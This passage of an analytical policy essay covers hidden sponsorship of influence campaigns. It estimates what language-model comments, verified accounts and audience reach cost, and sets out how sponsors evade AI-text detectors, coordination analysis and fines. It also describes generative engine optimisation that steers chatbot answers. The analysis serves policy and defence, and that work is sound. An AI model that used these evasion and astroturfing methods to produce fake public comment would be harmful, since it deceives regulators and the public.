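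Disclosure can also affect a campaign before anybody reads it. The companies in the front-group experiment lost enough reputation to worry a cautious manager, and a sponsor that expects to be named may choose milder arguments or decide not to fund the campaign. But a disclosure rule has this effect only on sponsors who expect it to expose them. In the United States, independent groups spent more than $4 billion on the 2024 elections, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a research and advocacy organisation that favours stronger disclosure. It says the current rules reveal too much about some donors and leave others completely hidden.

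## Which costs remain when writing is nearly free

A sponsor that has to buy a lot from other people runs a higher risk of exposure, because each purchase leaves a record and somebody who remembers it. Language models have made one of these purchases almost unnecessary. But the cost of a campaign, C, has several other parts:

C = S + N(w + a + d)

S is the cost of planning, and N is the number of messages. Each message costs w to write, a to supply with an identity or account, and d to deliver to the people the sponsor wants to influence. The formula is a simplification, since one account can post many messages and one newspaper article can reach more people than thousands of comments.

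### Writing 20,000 comments

Suppose a sponsor wants 20,000 comments, about as many as Southern California's air quality board received, each different and about 150 words long. A paid writer who finishes ten an hour would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. At $20 an hour, the comments would cost $40,000, or $2 each.

Some writers work for much less. Reported wages at Russian propaganda operations between 2014 and 2022 ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, according to Musser (2023), *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. At those rates, the 20,000 comments would cost between about $2,800 and $19,000. Musser estimated that social media posts, which are shorter, cost 6 cents to $1.91 each, averaging 44 cents.

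The price of a model's work depends on tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each comment takes 500 tokens of instructions and 200 tokens of text, the whole job needs 10 million tokens of input and 4 million of output. At the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, as of late November 2026, it would cost:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 20,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
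| gpt-6-luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $3 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | $2 | $10 | $60 |
| gpt-6-astra | $10 | $50 | $300 |

Some models also reason before they answer. If they used 1,000 tokens of reasoning per comment, charged as output, the totals would rise to $13, $260 and $1,300. A sponsor who can wait could pay less, since OpenAI's *Pricing*, a list from September, lists batch processing at half price.

These figures assume that nobody reads the comments before they go out. If someone paid $20 an hour spent a minute on each, the review would cost about $6,700, far more than the writing. Musser found the same pattern in 2023, when models were less reliable. A model saved money once about a quarter of its drafts were usable. If three quarters were usable, it cut the cost of a post by about two thirds, and most of the remaining cost was wages. A sponsor can skip the review, but a reviewer might have caught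 the email that thanked Wayne Nastri for opposing his own staff's rule.

The saving is large in proportion but modest in dollars. It would hardly have mattered to the broadband industry, which paid 49 cents a comment in 2017 for mostly copied text. Models make more difference to a sponsor with only a few hundred dollars, or to one that wants 20,000 differently worded comments.

### The price of an account

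Most platforms require users to enter a code sent by text message when they open an account. Companies with thousands of SIM cards sell these codes to people who want fake accounts. Researchers at Cambridge have tracked the prices daily since July 2024, for more than 500 platforms, and describe the market in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). The average prices below, for the year to July 2025, come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The last column assumes a separate account for each comment.

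| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification | 20,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $1,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2,000 |
| United States | $0.26 | $5,200 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $64,800 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $98,600 |

The researchers attribute the high Japanese and Australian prices to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index gives more weight to prices at which sellers offer many verifications, according to its *Methodology*. It therefore measures asking prices rather than sale prices.

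Buying a code also doesn't guarantee a working account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. At the average American price, a buyer who also had to pay for failed attempts would spend about $1.24 per working account with the first seller and at most 29 cents with the second.

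A sponsor who wants 20,000 separate American identities would now pay much more for the accounts than for the text. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the Cambridge researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that "the costs are absolutely trivial," which is true for a campaign with only a few hundred accounts.

Expensive phone numbers protect some platforms more than others. In the month before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from. The study found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. An operator can open a Facebook account with a cheap Russian number and then use it to post about Japan.

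Sponsors can also rent accounts that somebody else has already opened. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) tested this market in autumn 2025 for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, they report paying €121 for 17,442 fake comments under their own advertisements, or about 0.7 cents each, including the use of the accounts. Sellers can charge so little because they use the same accounts for many customers, which also makes the accounts easier to recognise.

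Five weeks after the purchases, platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the fake accounts the researchers identified, compared with 13% in 2024. X removed 82% and TikTok 4%. Removals make a long campaign more expensive because it has to replace its accounts, but a public consultation can be over in five weeks.

### Names, audiences and planning

An agency that takes comments by email or through a web form may require only a name and address, not an account. The companies that gathered comments for the broadband industry copied names they already held, which cost them almost nothing until New York's attorney general found out. Honest organisers have to ask people to take part. If CiviClick contacted half a million people and about 4% responded, it made 25 contacts for each supporter. At an assumed cost of one cent per contact, a real supporter costs 25 cents; at ten cents, $2.50.

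Posting is free, but reaching an audience usually costs money. The Riga researchers bought fake accounts that were ready to place advertisements, and spent €130 on campaigns that received 206,234 views, or about 63 cents per thousand. But a view is a weak measure of attention. *Live Monitoring Bulgarian Parliamentary Elections 2026* (2026), a report by the Balkan Free Media Initiative (BFMI) and the media-monitoring company Sensika, notes that videos start automatically when a user scrolls to them.

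The trust of an established newspaper's readers is harder to buy in bulk than fake accounts. No index tracks its price, but the case of the invented Dr Godsin suggests that it can be worth more than a thousand such accounts.

Chatbots are becoming another outlet that sponsors want to influence. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that help clients appear in chatbots' answers. These companies write many versions of a text to match the questions people are likely to ask, and place them on websites that chatbots often cite. A reader who asks for the best office chair may then get a manufacturer's argument without an advertising label. Wen and colleagues studied products, not politics, but a gas company could use the same method to influence answers about heating rules. The paper recommends that chatbots disclose commercial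 influence in the answer itself, which would be difficult when the developer does not know who paid for the pages the chatbot retrieved.

Planning is the hardest cost to estimate. Matt Klink, for example, has not revealed what he charged for his campaign in Southern California. Technical preparation takes little time. Dawkins and colleagues needed between ten minutes and three hours to fine-tune each model to write like ordinary Twitter users. OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning service to new customers, but half of the models in that experiment were versions of Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and adapt.

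### When a fine deters

A sponsor required to identify itself can also treat the fine for hiding as a cost. Suppose hiding is worth H to the sponsor, the fine is F, and the probability that an authority detects the offence and imposes the fine is q. Hiding then costs the sponsor qF on average, so the fine deters it only if qF is greater than H, or equivalently, if q is greater than H/F.

For a first offence, Bulgaria's media law sets a maximum fine of 15,000 leva, or about €7,670. If hiding is worth €2,000 to a sponsor, the chance of detection has to exceed 26% to deter it. If hiding is worth €50,000, even certain detection would not deter the sponsor, because it would still be more than €42,000 better off after paying the fine. Doubling the fine for a repeated offence would not change this. Mayors never fined anyone under the earlier version of the law, so the chance of a penalty was practically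 zero.

The law also fines the outlet, although the sponsor is the one who gains from secrecy. A sponsor could cover the fine by paying the newspaper €7,670 more.

This calculation assumes that a sponsor keeps the €50,000 after being caught. A gas company would keep it if an authority identified the company a year after the ministry had dropped its rule. But if the company's name came out before the decision, it would lose the advantage of hiding and also pay the fine. Together these would deter it if q exceeded H/(H + F), which is 87% in this example. That detection rate is still unrealistic, but certain detection would now deter the company. A regulator that can impose only a small fine therefore gains more by acting before the decision than by investigating more thoroughly afterwards.

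The larger the fine, the less often an authority needs to detect violations to deter them. The EU's advertising rules allow a fine of up to €30 million for a company with a turnover of €500 million. If the authority imposed the maximum, a one-in-600 chance of detection would be enough to offset a benefit of €50,000. A fixed fine of that size would also deter a village association from printing a leaflet, which is a good reason to tie fines to turnover. Damage to reputation works like an additional fine, but only for sponsors that have a good reputation.

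### Detecting machines and detecting coordination

AI detectors are a poor way to raise the chance of catching a sponsor. Dawkins and colleagues tested detectors on equal numbers of human-written and machine-written tweets. The best detector was right 99.9% of the time when the machine-written tweets came from the standard version of GPT-4o, but accuracy fell to 71.6% after they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 tweets. If a detector with that lower accuracy made errors equally often on both kinds of text, it would wrongly flag about 28 of every 100 people who wrote their own comments.

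Even that result required ideal conditions, because the detector had trained on posts from the same fine-tuned model. An investigator would rarely have access to a sponsor's private model. GPTZero, a commercial detector without such training, fell from 94.5% to 49.4%, no better than chance.

Even a perfect detector could only establish that a machine wrote a text, not who ordered it. Coordination analysis gets closer to identifying the sponsor because it connects accounts to each other. Keller, Schoch and two colleagues first developed their method, which searches for identical posts published almost simultaneously, using a campaign by the South Korean secret service. The names of that campaign's accounts came from agents' laptops. When Schoch and colleagues later applied the method to the Russian campaign aimed at the United States, it linked accounts that posed as Black Lives Matter activists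 to accounts that posed as Trump supporters. A reader of the posts alone would hardly have suspected that these accounts had a common operator.

This search fails if a model rewords every message, but investigators can still detect accounts that all boost the same post, unless the operator spreads their activity over several hours. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* reports that Chinese and Iranian campaigns from 2019, before language models were common, showed little or no coordination at short intervals, although later ones did show it. A lack of coordinated posts is therefore weak evidence that a campaign is genuine.

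Bulgaria's April 2026 election shows how much outsiders have to guess about whether online attention was bought. One post by a Vazrazhdane candidate with 223 followers attracted about 187,000 views and interactions. BFMI and Sensika treat such a ratio as a reason to look more closely, but a platform can produce the same ratio by recommending a popular post to strangers, without anyone buying views. BFMI and Sensika say a definite answer would require platform data, which no Bulgarian institution had requested and the platforms had not volunteered.

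Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether enforcement works. TikTok removed 34 accounts associated with Peevski's party, and BFMI and Sensika link this to a 50% fall in the reach of content about the party and its politicians. But the reach of similar content about GERB fell by 49%. GERB's audience was mostly on Facebook, and Facebook's owner, Meta, said it had found no coordinated inauthentic behaviour by its own definition. Something other than the removals may explain most of both declines.

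### Where to put the duty

Since neither kind of analysis identifies the payer, a disclosure law has to make somebody keep a record that does. The choice of who should keep it also determines who can check it and who bears the burden:

| Who has the duty | Existing record | Who can check it | How a sponsor can evade it | Burden on small groups and anonymous speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Bank statements, invoices and contracts | An authority with the power to inspect accounts | Paying through another company, or using its own staff | Light, if small campaigns are exempt. A person who speaks only for herself has nothing to declare. |
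| Paid intermediary | The client's instructions, invoices and drafts | An authority, and journalists if the law gives them access | Hiring a firm abroad, or using a front group as the client | Volunteers are exempt. Firms that serve small groups may charge more to cover the paperwork. |
| Outlet | Invoices for paid articles, but only the contributor's word for free ones | The editor and a media regulator | Offering articles free through an expert or front group | Local outlets get more paperwork. Whistleblowers are at risk if every author has to be named in print. |
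| Platform | Phone numbers, login data and advertising payments | The platform, and authorities or researchers with access to its data | Buying verified accounts and spreading posts over several platforms | Heavy, if every user has to prove who they are. |
| AI provider | Prompts, drafts and customers' payment details | The provider, or a court that orders it to hand them over | Using a downloaded model | The provider has to monitor the private drafts of people who have done nothing wrong. |

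The payer always knows who is behind the campaign, but an authority has to know whose accounts to inspect. Intermediaries are easier to find because they advertise for clients, and one consultancy's books may list several sponsors. A legislature could require both payers and intermediaries to disclose. A gas company that left a €300,000 campaign out of its declaration would then risk being exposed by its consultancy's report of the payment.

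This would work for consultancies that want to stay in business, but hardly for sellers of fake comments. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined ten of the payments that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues made in their experiment, and could reliably trace only four from start to finish. The sellers took cryptocurrency and usually had it sent to wallets that mixed many customers' money. Such sellers can be small businesses; one based in Russia received an estimated $265,261 in two years.

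An outlet can at least ask contributors to state in writing whether anyone paid for or directed their article. It cannot verify the answer, but a prosecutor could use a false statement as evidence, and an engineer who would stay silent about a €200 fee may not want to sign a lie. An editor who knows a whistleblower's name could still protect her by not printing it.

Platforms have the best evidence of coordination but do not always act on it. After the Riga researchers reported some of their posts to TikTok, it removed the fake activity from those posts, but similar activity remained on posts they had not reported. Requiring platforms to preserve evidence of coordination and give it to an authority investigating a particular campaign would intrude much less on anonymous users than requiring everyone to identify themselves.

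Musser's analysis suggests why a duty on AI providers would deter few sponsors. Musser assumed that a blocked user needs half an hour to two hours to open a new account. A provider that caught one in ten harmful outputs would then make its model useless to propagandists if they had no alternative. But if a freely available model was 90% as good, even the best monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, or less than 2.5 cents per post. Providers' records can still expose operators who use hosted models.

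Any of these duties needs an exemption for small campaigns, but a spending threshold alone is less useful when writing is cheap. A law that covered only campaigns costing more than €5,000 would exempt a company that spent $3 on 20,000 machine-written comments. A legislature could add a second threshold based on the number of messages or identities that one organiser controls or recruits. A residents' association that asked its 2,000 members to write would then have to disclose that it organised the letters, which most associations would be glad to do. McIntyre would still be exempt and could hand out her leaflets without putting her name on them.

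### Verified commenters

Agencies that collect public comments can also check the commenters. A resident could prove her identity once to an independent service, which would confirm to the agency, without giving her name, that she is a real person and has not already commented. This would have stopped most of the fake comments of 2017, whether a person, a copying program or a language model had produced them.

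The cost would fall mainly on large campaigns, since a resident needs one verification and a campaign with invented supporters needs thousands. Judging by the account prices, stricter checks may raise that cost. A Japanese phone verification costs about 19 times as much as an American one, though SIM card prices account for part of the difference. Sellers would look for ways round the checks. *Account Farmers and Sellers*, by the security company DomainTools, describes a Chinese-language wholesaler that advertises TikTok accounts as already verified under a real name. The advertisement suggests there is demand for such accounts, though it does not prove that they work.

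Verification does not reveal sponsors, so the form would also have to ask whether an organisation had invited or paid the commenter to write, and if so, which one. Many commenters would know only the name of a front group, but the agency could then ask that group who its client is.

Some people, such as tenants who fear their landlord or immigrants without the right documents, have good reasons to avoid identity checks. They may not trust an agency's promise that the service will keep their names secret. An agency could keep accepting unverified comments and consider their arguments, but leave those comments out when it counts supporters and opponents.

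### A sponsor who pays no one

A sponsor who runs the whole campaign alone leaves none of the payment records, and at least the writing can be done without outside help. When Olejnik generated political replies on ordinary hardware, a copy of one of his models also rated the results, in 115,200 checks, so nobody had to read them. A model may overrate its own output, which makes the high scores less convincing, but this matters little to a sponsor who only needs passable comments.

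If the sponsor sends the comments to an agency that does not check names, the accounts and delivery cost nothing either. C is then little more than S, which may be a few evenings of the sponsor's own time. The student who apparently filed 7.7 million comments in 2017 came close to this low cost without a language model to vary the text.

Olejnik suggests that AI personas might be detectable because they are too consistent, since real people change their tone from one discussion to the next. He did not test this on a real campaign, and even if the method worked, it would only show that the comments were fake.

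A legislature can still require such a sponsor to identify itself, but the duty would be almost unenforceable. If the chance of detection was 1% and hiding was worth €50,000 to the sponsor, the fine would have to exceed €5 million to deter it. A court might well find that disproportionate, especially if the evidence was a statistical guess about who wrote the comments.

Few companies could keep a campaign as private as an owner who does everything himself on his own computer. A gas company, for example, has to give the job to an employee, who draws a salary, has a manager and may one day leave on bad terms. Protecting or rewarding whistleblowers could therefore help expose a campaign that involves no outside payment, but it would not help against an owner working alone.

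An agency can do more against a hidden sponsor by reducing the value of hiding than by raising the fine. Invented comments are valuable mainly because officials treat the number of comments as a measure of public opinion. A board that wants to know how many residents oppose a rule could instead survey a random sample of them, because filing more comments would not change who is in the sample.
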